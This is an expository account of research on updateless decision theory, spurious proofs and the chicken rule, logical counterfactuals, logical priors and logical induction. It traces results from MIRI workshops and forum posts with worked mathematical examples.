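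Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent game that needs no Omega. Alice draws a card, which is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, and she then loses a dollar. Showing low cards costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses only 25 cents each time. If Alice decides afresh after seeing each card, she will show the low ones, so she can't keep a high card secret from someone who understands how she decides.

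Readers of Nesov's post objected that there might also be a being that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If p is the probability of meeting this being instead of Omega, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only when p is below about one third. Nobody has a good reason to expect the other being, so the objection doesn't justify refusing, but it shows how heavily the theory relies on the agent's initial beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant note that those beliefs have to cover every situation the agent might meet, and that a realistic agent keeps thinking of new possibilities.

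Wei Dai had stated the theory in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His agent considers what would follow if its program, given its present input, returned one output instead of another. In counterfactual mugging, the output "pay" loses $100 if the coin lands one way and makes Omega's prediction favourable if it lands the other way. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gave the later version, UDT 1.1, as a formula for the value of a whole policy f:

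EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its value, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows policy f. The agent follows the policy with the highest sum of M(f, E)U(E) over all possible histories.

The difficulty is in M, which Dai left to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would somehow estimate the consequences of each output. Dai called the handling of such uncertainty an open problem. According to MIRI, participants in the September 2013 workshop made some progress on formalising the theory and produced new test cases such as the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. But the main formal version is older than the workshops.

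### Searching for proofs

In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev replaced Dai's intuition with proof. In his *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the world is a program U that calculates a payoff, and the agent is a program A that U runs. A has the source code of both. Without a safeguard that Slepnev added, the agent works like this:

1. For each action a, find a number u such that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if A returns a, then U returns u".
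2. Take the action with the highest u.

In Newcomb's problem, U runs A once to decide whether to fill box B and again to see which boxes the agent takes. Both runs use the same program, so they return the same answer. U's code alone is enough for PA to prove "if A returns 'one box', then U returns 1,000,000" and "if A returns 'two boxes', then U returns 1,000". The agent therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000, without having to simulate itself. The same method makes it cooperate with an identical program in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

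Benson-Tilsen (2014) explains that the agent needs a halting oracle to determine whether a proof exists, because otherwise its search might never end. A more serious problem is that PA might prove other things about the action the agent doesn't take.

### The 5-and-10 problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent is a program that looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields x and taking the $10 yields y, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5.

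Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. The agent will find a proof that favours the $5, and will take it.
2. The first half of P is then true, since the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In formal logic "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
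4. PA can follow this reasoning by examining the code, so it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The conditional that PA proved is true, but only because the agent gives up the $10, and the agent gives up the $10 because of the proof. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of proof spurious. A longer search only makes the agent more likely to find one.

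The program above is a slightly unfair example of a proof-based agent, because it takes the $10 only by default. A program that searched for any proofs about the two actions, shortest first, would quickly find the non-spurious ones and take the $10. But someone could rewrite the world program so that it behaved the same way but was harder to analyse. The non-spurious proofs would then get longer, while the spurious ones, which hardly depend on how the world works, could stay short.

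According to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. The post describes an agent that accepts a proof from outside, checks it, and takes the action the proof recommends. A malicious proof searcher can control such an agent using only valid proofs. This is awkward for designs that rely on a checker to make an untrusted suggester safe, like the one Fallenstein and Soares used to study self-trust. MIRI released Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* as one of the reports from its December 2013 workshop.

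### Playing chicken

Slepnev's safeguard adds a step at the beginning. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes that action immediately. He called this playing chicken with the universe.

Suppose that PA proved both "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". Then PA would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The extra step would then make the agent take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. As long as PA proves only truths, this can't happen, so PA can prove only the correct value for each action. The agent takes the $10, and by the same argument it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

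The rule works by keeping the agent from proving that it won't take a given action, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent has sensible beliefs about what would happen if it took that action. Fallenstein showed this with another choice between two actions. Action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it pays nothing. There is no such proof, so action 1 would pay $10, but the agent takes action 2.

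1. Let Q be "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $0", and suppose PA proves Q.
2. Unless the chicken rule applies, the agent compares $0 with $5 and takes action 2.
3. So if it takes action 1, the rule must have applied, which means that PA proved it wouldn't take action 1. In that case action 1 pays nothing, so Q is true.
4. PA therefore proves □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

PA can't rule out the case in step 3 because it can't prove its own consistency. When the agent considers taking action 1, it is considering a world in which PA is inconsistent.

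Agents that use probabilities have similar trouble. If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, the probability of any outcome given that action is 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the probability is defined but may still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe a robot that almost always goes left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, so it expects going right to be a disaster and therefore goes left.

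The robot could learn better by occasionally choosing at random, as long as it couldn't predict when. This often works, but not when others respond to what the agent is like. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft. An agent that learned from such experiments would conclude that stealing is worthwhile, but it would never get the job if its policy were to steal.

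### Two theorems about fair problems

*Welcome!* announced two results on how well proof-based UDT can do, and Fallenstein proved them on the forum in November 2014. They concern a version that Slepnev had expressed in the provability logic GL, which was also used for the modal agents from the April 2013 workshop. This agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and takes the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

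A decision problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, and not on how it reached its decision. Let **a** stand for the list of statements "the agent takes action 1", "the agent takes action 2" and so on, let **b** be the same list for another agent, and let P(**a**) be the list of statements about which outcome occurs. The problem is provably fair if GL proves

(**a** ↔ **b**) → (P(**a**) ↔ P(**b**))

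A decision problem is provably fair if GL proves that agents which act alike get the same outcome. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem is provably fair. A Prisoner's Dilemma against FairBot is not, because FairBot responds to what it can prove about a player's move, and two players may make the same move when only one of them can be proved to make it.

The discouraging theorem is that every modal decision theory T fails on some provably fair problem where another modal decision theory does better. The problem pays $5 for the action that T takes on that same problem and $10 for any other action. GL's method for eliminating self-reference ensures that such a problem exists. T gets $5, and a theory that takes a different action gets $10. Fallenstein calls such problems "evil", but they are fair by the definition because any agent that takes the same action gets the same payment. A LessWrong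 contributor writing as drnickbone had already made the argument in words.

Encouragingly, Fallenstein proves that for every provably fair problem P, there is a true sentence φ such that UDT does as well on P as any agent can, if it searches for proofs in PA + φ. The proof lets φ be the true list of which action leads to which outcome. Since P is provably fair, PA + φ proves that the agent itself will get the listed outcome for each action. Working down the outcomes from best to worst, the agent will reach the best achievable one and take an action that leads to it. A spurious proof can't stop it earlier. If it found a proof that some action led to a better outcome, it would take that action and, since PA + φ proves only truths, would get an outcome that no agent can get.

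The theorems don't conflict, because in one the problem is designed to defeat a given decision theory, while in the other the axioms are chosen to suit a given problem. In the problem that defeats UDT with PA, for example, UDT with strong enough axioms can work out what the weaker version does, do something else and collect $10. This stronger version has an evil problem of its own, which a still stronger version can solve, but no version can solve them all.

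Choosing φ this way gives the agent the answers, which looks like cheating. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, also by Fallenstein, makes the theorem more convincing. Following a suggestion by Paul Christiano, Fallenstein proved that UDT does at least as well as any given modal decision theory on a provably fair problem if UDT's axioms let it prove what action that theory would take and what outcome it would get. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then worked out that it is enough to add axioms saying that PA is consistent, that PA with this addition is consistent, and so on for enough steps, rather than a special list. The designer still has to know how many steps are enough, but no longer has to know the answer. Fallenstein also checked that the result holds for agents that play chicken.

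These results originated outside the workshops. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proved an earlier version, for proofs of limited length, when Easwaran visited MIRI for two days in 2014.

An evil problem may not reveal any fault in the agent it defeats. A different agent in T's place would get $10, but the problem depends on what T does, so T itself would still have got $5 if it had chosen differently. Asking what would have happened if this same program had returned something else requires a logical counterfactual, a statement of what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it doesn't give. A decision problem into which any agent can be inserted avoids the question, because whoever wrote it has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant think that most of the difficulty lies in making this separation, which an agent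 inside the world has to do for itself.

### Outthinking the predictor

In Gary Drescher's puzzle "agent simulates predictor", a UDT agent does badly because it has too much computing power. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem can't simulate the agent, but can reason briefly about how the agent makes decisions. The predictor fills box B only if it can prove in that time that the agent will take one box. The agent has far more computing power, so it simulates the predictor in full.

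The agent now knows what is in box B, and it gains $1,000 by taking both boxes whether B is full or empty. The predictor can work out without simulating anything that the agent will take both, so it leaves B empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that visibly took one box without simulating the predictor would have got $1,000,000.

Patrick LaVictoire examined a formal version in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015). In his model, the agent's proof system proves that taking one box yields $0 and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. He noted that the agent may be right to take both boxes, because its system doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. He still found it worrying that the agent's system proved only the wrong conditional, instead of both or neither.

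Soares and Fallenstein took another version from Slepnev, and *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes its rules. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows this and writes 9. The agent predicts the 9, so its best reply is 1.

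A reader objected to MIRI that an updateless agent should be one that people can't bully, for example one that always writes 5. MIRI replied that most people agree about how an ideal agent should behave, but nobody had managed to write down an algorithm that behaved that way. The theorem about fair problems doesn't help, because the predictor rewards an agent for being easy to reason about, not just for the box it takes.

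### Ranking counterfactuals by proof length

At the first introductory workshop on decision theory, in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if "if φ, then ψ" has a much shorter proof than "if φ, then not ψ", then ψ is what really would have happened if φ had been true. The idea was that spurious proofs about an action tend to be less direct than legitimate ones, because they go through the agent's own reasoning. Most participants thought the conjecture must be wrong, but they couldn't find a good counterexample and named it the Trolljecture. Garrabrant deliberately left it informal, since an exact definition of "really would have happened" would already have solved many of the open problems.

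Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample, and set it out in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and nothing if it isn't. Action 2 pays $5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it would pay $10. PA can't prove its own consistency, so the agent takes action 2. Since PA is in fact consistent, action 1 would have paid $10. PA proves that it would have paid nothing:

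1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Its search must have succeeded, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $10".
2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the agent gets $10, and hence that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so action 1 pays nothing.

PA has no proof of the opposite conditional, so by Garrabrant's test the agent would have got nothing. The conjecture still fails if the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length, because the argument above stays short while any proof of the $10 conditional must exceed the limit.

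Eisenstat attributed the problem to the backward inference in step 1, from the action to the successful search that must have caused it. The same kind of inference would lead someone to conclude that moving a barometer's needle would change the weather. In statistical models of cause and effect, researchers avoid this mistake by cutting the links between an event and its causes before they suppose that the event is different, but nobody had an equivalent operation for logic.

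LaVictoire revived the conjecture at the third introductory workshop on decision theory, in August 2015, with the mathematician Jonathan Lee and the computer scientist Holger Dell. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes their idea, which is to start from premises that contradict each other and see what follows most quickly. Let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from the premises. The score of φ is

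ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(φ) + d(¬φ))

If proving φ takes 100 steps and proving its negation takes 9,900, φ scores 0.99. In Eisenstat's example, the premises are PA, the consistency of PA, and the false statement that the agent takes action 1. The $10 payment follows almost immediately from the problem's definition. Proving that the payment is $0 requires Gödel's theorem and takes much longer, so $10 scores close to 1, as it should.

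Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a stronger form of this proposal, in which the premises include that everything PA proves is true. Let X be a hard mathematical statement with no short proof or disproof. Action a pays $10 if X is true and nothing if X is false, and action b pays $5. The agent takes a only if it finds a short proof that a pays $10. It finds none, so it takes b. But if we assume that the agent takes a, we can prove in a few steps that a pays $10, even when X is false, because the agent must have found the short proof and whatever PA proves is true. LaVictoire added a note to his post saying that this version had failed too. When someone asked how the scores would handle "agent simulates predictor", the best guess in the discussion was that a full box and an empty box would each score about one half, which would be of little use.

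A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, built proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. One reader of LaVictoire's post defended his measure, arguing that an agent has to reason backwards a short way to handle other programs related to its own. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent that supposes it takes one box has to infer that the predictor's calculation also came out as "one box". Without such inferences the agent would take both boxes, but if it could make all of them, it would accept Eisenstat's proofs. Neither workshop found a rule for deciding which inferences to allow.

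## Probabilities for unproved mathematics

An agent that acts only on proofs has no basis for a decision that depends on a statement it has neither proved nor disproved. But a person who has never calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of π will still put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. In their work on logical uncertainty, MIRI researchers studied how to assign such probabilities well.

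*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this digit to show why standard probability theory does not help. Let φ be the claim that the digit is a 7, and suppose φ is true.

1. Anyone with enough time can prove φ by computing the digit, so "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" is a theorem too.
2. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.
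3. φ must therefore be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which is certain.

If φ is false, the same argument makes its negation certain, so anyone who follows the rules must already know the digit. The statistician I. J. Good noticed the problem in 1950. One remedy is to ignore an implication until someone proves it, but this doesn't determine what the probability should be before then.

The rules do describe the beliefs a reasoner should eventually reach. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent assignment of probabilities is a weighted mixture of the complete and consistent ways of deciding the sentences that the axioms leave open. Someone who could think forever might hold such beliefs. No program can compute a coherent assignment, though some are computable in the limit. The 2013 workshops were mostly about which coherent assignment to approach, and the later work was about how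 a program's estimates should behave before they converge.

### A theory drawn at random

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) was the starting point. Demski imagined building a mathematical theory by chance:

- Draw a sentence at random, with probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length, so that short sentences come up more often.
- Keep it, unless it contradicts the sentences kept so far or already follows from them.
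- Repeat forever.

The probability of φ is the chance that φ is true in the resulting theory. If the process starts from the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), every theorem gets probability 1 and undecidable sentences get probabilities between 0 and 1. No sentence that might be true gets probability 0, because a short sentence always has a fair chance of coming up early. A program can approximate these probabilities by searching longer and longer proofs for contradictions.

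Demski's prior handles general laws poorly. One such law is Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who has checked a billion even numbers ought to be more confident of it than someone who has checked ten, and Gaifman proposed requiring that this confidence approach certainty as the number of examples grows without limit. Demski's prior doesn't meet this requirement, because "there is a counterexample" is consistent with any number of favourable examples, and its chance of being drawn never falls below a fixed minimum.

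### The July theorem

At the July 2013 workshop, Demski proposed modifying his prior to meet Gaifman's requirement. He reported the outcome a few days later in a mailing-list discussion, *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (Laurent, 2013). In its full form, the requirement is far too strong, because a reasoner that met it and knew the basic facts of arithmetic would know every truth of arithmetic, which no program can even approach. The reasoner would be right about every sentence that begins with a single "there is", since one example proves such a sentence, and Gaifman's requirement would make it right about every sentence that begins with a single "for every". It could then treat these sentences as known facts, and the same argument would make it right about sentences with two such phrases, then three, and so on.

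The natural compromise is to require confidence only in Π1 sentences. A Π1 sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, states that every number has some property that a computer can check. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y". An example is the twin prime conjecture, which states that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

Will Sawin, a mathematician then at Princeton, proved that even the compromise has a bad consequence. As MIRI summarised the report that he wrote with Demski, any such distribution gives arbitrarily low probabilities to some short Π2 sentences that are true. It is easy to see why some true Π2 sentences must even get probability zero:

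1. Suppose a program's estimates approach a coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. It also gives probability 1 to every true sentence of the form "there is an x such that for every y …", because a true Π1 sentence implies it.
2. The negation of a false Π2 sentence has this form, so every false Π2 sentence gets probability 0.
3. Suppose every true Π2 sentence got a probability above 0. A Π2 sentence would then be true exactly when there was a stage after which the program's estimates always stayed above some fixed fraction.
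4. That condition has the form "there is … such that for every …". It would turn every question about the truth of a Π2 sentence into a question of the opposite form, and logicians have proved that no such translation exists.

Marcus Hutter, whose own prior met Gaifman's requirement in full, defended it in the same discussion. He regarded it as an ideal to approximate and wrote that he knew of no other method that got induction right, at least for hypotheses of practical interest. But a reasoner that updates by the usual rules can never raise a probability of zero, so Sawin's theorem describes a serious fault, which seems worse than being slightly unsure of a true law forever.

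Demski told the mailing list in August that he had been slow to circulate the proof because nobody was sure it was new. MIRI released the report in December 2014.

### Ninety per cent of a googol

In December 2013, participants at another workshop looked for the best prior. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn's report on the workshop, lists what they wanted. A program should be able to compute the prior and update it quickly. The probabilities should converge as the reasoner considers more sentences, and no sentence that might be true should get a negligible probability. A reasoner who learns that 90% of a sequence of statements are true should give each of them a probability of about 0.9, unless logic requires a different value. Paul Christiano had noticed that Demski's prior seemed to fail this last requirement.

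In Hahn's example, a property Q is unrelated to anything else in mathematics, and the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ have it. Demski's process decides each number as it comes up, in effect by a fair coin toss. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ numbers, it has decided that half of them lack Q. These make up the full 10% that can lack Q, so all the remaining numbers must have it.

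If the numbers came up in random order, this would be harmless. Each number would have a 20% chance of being decided by a coin flip and an 80% chance of coming later, when Q is guaranteed, so its probability of having Q would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But numbers with short descriptions come up first. For example, the last hundred digits before the decimal point in 7^(7^(7^7)) × π form a number that looks random, but its description takes less than a line, so the process gives it a probability of about 0.5 of having Q. In effect, the prior makes easily described numbers the most likely exceptions to any statistical rule.

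A reader of *Results from MIRI's December workshop* objected that Hahn had conditioned incorrectly. The coin tosses initially make all patterns of truth and falsehood equally likely. A reasoner who learns that 90% of the statements are true should discard every pattern that doesn't fit, and by symmetry each statement then has probability 0.9. The reader was right about the example as written. Hahn, who had written the report in a hurry, conceded that it might contain a mistake, but he had a fix.

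Let q be the statement that exactly one of three statements a, b and c is true. The process can also draw q. Suppose it decides a first, then q, then b and c. If q is true, a is true half the time, and b and c are each true only a quarter of the time, although q is symmetric in all three. The order in which the process draws sentences therefore matters, and Christiano's worry still holds despite the objection, though the figure of 0.5 does not follow from the original calculation.

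The participants had several ideas for a better prior. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent assignment that maximised something like entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. Hahn thought it more promising to change the information given from "90% of the statements are true" to "a statement drawn at random, with short ones favoured, is true with probability 0.9". But the language had no way to refer to the probability of drawing each statement. Hahn said that none of the ideas was a complete proposal.

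### The Benford test

By 2015 Scott Garrabrant and a group around him in Los Angeles were studying the guesses a program makes before it has computed the answer. A prior concerns beliefs at the end of an infinite process, so a program could meet every requirement on those beliefs and still make absurd guesses about any particular digit until it computed that digit. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) instead required the program to answer within a time limit and asked whether its answer was sensible.

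The Benford test uses a sequence of rapidly growing numbers. The first is 3³, or 27. The second is 3²⁷, which is about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below it, and the tower is 7.6 trillion levels high. Later numbers grow faster still. All of them are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, by which a number begins with the digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). Nobody is ever likely to learn the first digit of the third number. Someone who has to judge quickly whether it is a 1 can do no better than assign a probability of log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. A program passes the test if the probability it gives to a first digit of 1 approaches that figure as the numbers grow.

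A programmer could write the figure into the program, so Garrabrant and colleagues generalised the test. The program must find the right frequency p for every sequence of provable or refutable sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. Roughly, a sequence qualifies if no short, fast program can pick out a part of it where the share of true sentences differs from p by more than chance would allow.

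To assign a probability to a sentence, the algorithm tests every candidate value using pairs of short programs. The first program picks a class of sentences that includes the given one, and the second then picks another class that includes it. The algorithm checks how often the sentences that belong to both classes have turned out to be true, and compares that frequency with the candidate. The first program is chosen to make the gap between them as large as possible, and the second to make it as small as possible. A gap counts for less when the programs are long or the sample is small. The algorithm returns the candidate with the smallest resulting gap.

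The algorithm passes the generalised test, and it also passes the original one if the first digits are as patternless as they look. Garrabrant and colleagues did not know whether its probabilities would converge for sentences that are neither provable nor refutable. They also left open whether any program could both pass the test and converge to a coherent probability assignment.

### Noticing patterns before the proofs arrive

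Others approached the problem through coherence. If a slow program f can output 0, output 1 or run forever on a particular input, a reasoner who can't yet run it should still notice that "f outputs 0" and "f outputs 1" exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) makes this kind of consistency a condition on the reasoner's probabilities. If a program can quickly write out three lists of sentences, and for every n exactly one of the three nth sentences is provably true, then the probabilities that the reasoner gives those three sentences at stage n must have a sum that approaches 1 as n grows.

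The condition requires the reasoner to learn to trust any reliable procedure that produces theorems. Suppose one list consists of theorems and the other two repeat "2 + 2 = 5" forever. Exactly one sentence is true at each step, so the probabilities of the theorems must approach 1, even if the proofs get longer so fast that the reasoner never comes close to finding them in time. Two further, minor conditions ensure that the reasoner's beliefs are also coherent in the limit.

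To meet the conditions, Garrabrant and colleagues changed Demski's prior so that it draws random computer programs instead of sentences. If everything a program prints is consistent with the theory so far, the process adds all of it to the theory at once. A short program that prints an endless list of theorems is likely to be drawn early, so the process accepts the whole list long before anyone could prove its later items. According to the forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant had developed the idea a year before the post.

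However, Garrabrant and colleagues said there was no reason to expect an inductively coherent reasoner to give a probability of 10% to the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π being a 7. Nobody knew how to combine the Benford algorithm, which could learn frequencies, with the inductively coherent algorithm, which could learn logical relations.

### The trolled mathematician

Another possibility was to keep ordinary probability theory but use it only on proofs that someone has found. The reasoner would start with a set of computable probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule whenever it saw a new theorem. In the forum post *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski showed that a mischievous teacher could lead such a reasoner anywhere by choosing which theorems to present, without ever telling a lie. The simplest form of the argument, mainly due to Garrabrant, applies to any sentence φ that the reasoner is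 unsure about:

1. No program can separate all provable sentences from all refutable ones. The reasoner's probabilities given φ are computable, so they can't do this either, and some theorem ψ must have a probability of one half or less given φ.
2. The teacher proves "if φ, then ψ". This is a theorem, because ψ is.
3. The reasoner discards the cases where φ is true and ψ is false, which make up at least half of φ's probability. It discards none of the cases where φ is false.
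4. The odds on φ therefore fall by at least half.

If the probability of φ starts at one half, the first such proof lowers it to one third or less, the next to one fifth, and the next to one ninth. Proofs of the form "if not φ, then ψ" raise it again by the same argument. If φ is undecidable, this can go on forever, with the probability coming arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 in turn. Something similar may happen to people. Demski suggested that someone's belief in the axiom of choice may fall when they learn of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a consequence of the axiom by which a ball can be cut into pieces and reassembled as two balls of the same size.

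Real mathematicians seldom face such a teacher, but Demski's main concern was that reasoners might mislead themselves through an unlucky choice of what to prove next. Someone at MIRI suggested that the problem came from ignoring the source of the information. For example, a person who sees only red balls taken from a ball pit will draw one conclusion if the balls were picked at random and another if they were picked by someone who likes red.

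Sam Eisenstat later made this idea work. According to *An Untrollable Mathematician*, his prior is Demski's original random sequence of sentences, except that the sentences need only be consistent by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". Eisenstat treated the sequence as the order in which the reasoner will see them. Any sentence that hasn't been contradicted always has some minimum chance of coming next, so no choice of theorems can push its probability below that minimum. The probabilities also converge to a coherent assignment.

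### Logical induction

By then Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor had found a more general answer. In *Logical Induction* they treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the 87,653rd digit a 10% chance of being a 7 has to buy or sell shares in that claim for 10 cents each.

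In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended probability theory by arguing that people whose beliefs break its rules will accept a set of bets on which they are certain to lose, known as a Dutch book. But a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't know all of mathematics, just by knowing one theorem that they don't. Ian Hacking asked for a weaker standard in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one when they adapted the Dutch book argument by limiting how much the bookmaker can compute.

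Their definition has four parts:

- **A deductive process** publishes a growing list of theorems, for example every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters on day n.
- **A market** is a computable list of prices for each day.
- **A trader** is a program that chooses each day what to buy and sell. It can see the day's prices, but the size of its orders must vary continuously with them. It is efficient if its computing time on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n³.
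- **Exploitation** depends on what the trader's holdings might be worth. On each day, one values them in every possible assignment of true and false that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but rise without any limit.

A market that no efficient trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

The definition of exploitation also covers shares that will never pay out. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and the market sells φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents. A trader buys ten shares of each for $5. Once the theorem is published, every remaining possibility makes at least one of the sentences true, so the holdings are worth at least $10. The trader is at least $5 ahead even though neither share will ever pay out. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could exploit it.

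### A trade on the digits of π

Suppose a market always charges 30 cents for a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7", for digits too distant for anyone to predict efficiently. A trader notices that only about one settled digit in ten has been a 7. It waits for each bet to settle before trading on a new digit. At a price of p dollars, it sells 5 × (p − 0.10) shares, or buys shares if this number is negative. The table gives the result over ten digits, one of which is a 7.

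| Price of a share | Trade on each digit | Profit over ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | Sells 1 share | $2.00 |
| 20 cents | Sells half a share | $0.50 |
| 10 cents | None | $0 |
| 6 cents | Buys a fifth of a share | $0.08 |

At 30 cents, the trader collects $3.00 from ten sales and pays out $1.00 for the single 7. It never has more than one bet open, so it risks only 70 cents at a time. An early run of 7s could cost it a few dollars, but as long as 7s eventually come up about one time in ten, its net loss never exceeds some fixed amount while its profits keep growing, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore can't keep charging 30 cents, or any other price that stays away from 10 cents.

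This guarantees nothing about the 87,653rd digit in particular. A trader can make only a limited amount from one wrong price, and the criterion allows any finite number of mistakes. Someone could replace the first million days of a logical inductor's prices with nonsense, and it would still be a logical inductor.

### How to set the prices

It is not obvious that such a market exists, because its prices must withstand traders who can see them. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents, a share is worth $1 and everyone should buy; at 50 cents or more, it is worthless and everyone should sell. Traders' orders are therefore required to vary continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must make no trade at some price in between.

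The algorithm uses this fact to set prices, and then combines all the efficient traders into one:

1. Take any single trader. For any list of prices, raise the price of each sentence by the number of shares that the trader would buy, or lower it by the number that it would sell, but keep it between 0 and $1. Because the trader responds continuously, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list of prices stays unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit whatever turns out to be true.
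2. A computer can find such prices to any accuracy it likes. The algorithm allows the trader a possible gain of at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on, which comes to less than $1 in total.
3. List all the efficient traders. For each one, make a version that can lose at most $1, another that can lose at most $2, and so on, by scaling down any trade that might break the limit.
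4. Combine these versions into one large trader, adding more of them each day. Multiply the trades of the kth trader's version with limit $b by 2 to the power of −(k + b). The large trader's possible losses then come to no more than $2.
5. Each day, set the prices that defeat the large trader.

Suppose some efficient trader exploited these prices. Its losses would be limited, so a version of it with a high enough loss limit could trade freely and would make unlimited profits. The large trader would receive a fixed fraction of those profits and lose at most $2 on everything else, so its own profits would be unlimited too. But at these prices the large trader never makes more than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

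### What follows from the criterion

*Logical Induction* lists seventeen properties that philosophers and computer scientists had wanted from such a reasoner. The algorithm is designed to have only two of them: a program can compute it, and nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten more follow without being built in, which is good evidence that the criterion captures something important.

Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, the price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents each time. Prices converge whatever order the theorems arrive in, so a teacher can't keep them swinging forever by choosing that order. The limiting prices are also coherent.

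Like the inductively coherent reasoner, a logical inductor learns to assign high probability to the theorems listed by any efficient procedure, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims. After enough of them had turned out to be right, Hardy could believe the next one without waiting for a proof. Unlike the inductively coherent reasoner, a logical inductor also assigns 10% probability to each possible value of a distant digit of π. It therefore combines the two lines of work from 2015 and 2016 in a single algorithm.

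A logical inductor's beliefs about its own current prices also become accurate, to within a small error. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, its price approaches 50 cents. This avoids paradox in the same way as the probabilistic truth predicate from the first workshop, but here a program can compute the probabilities.

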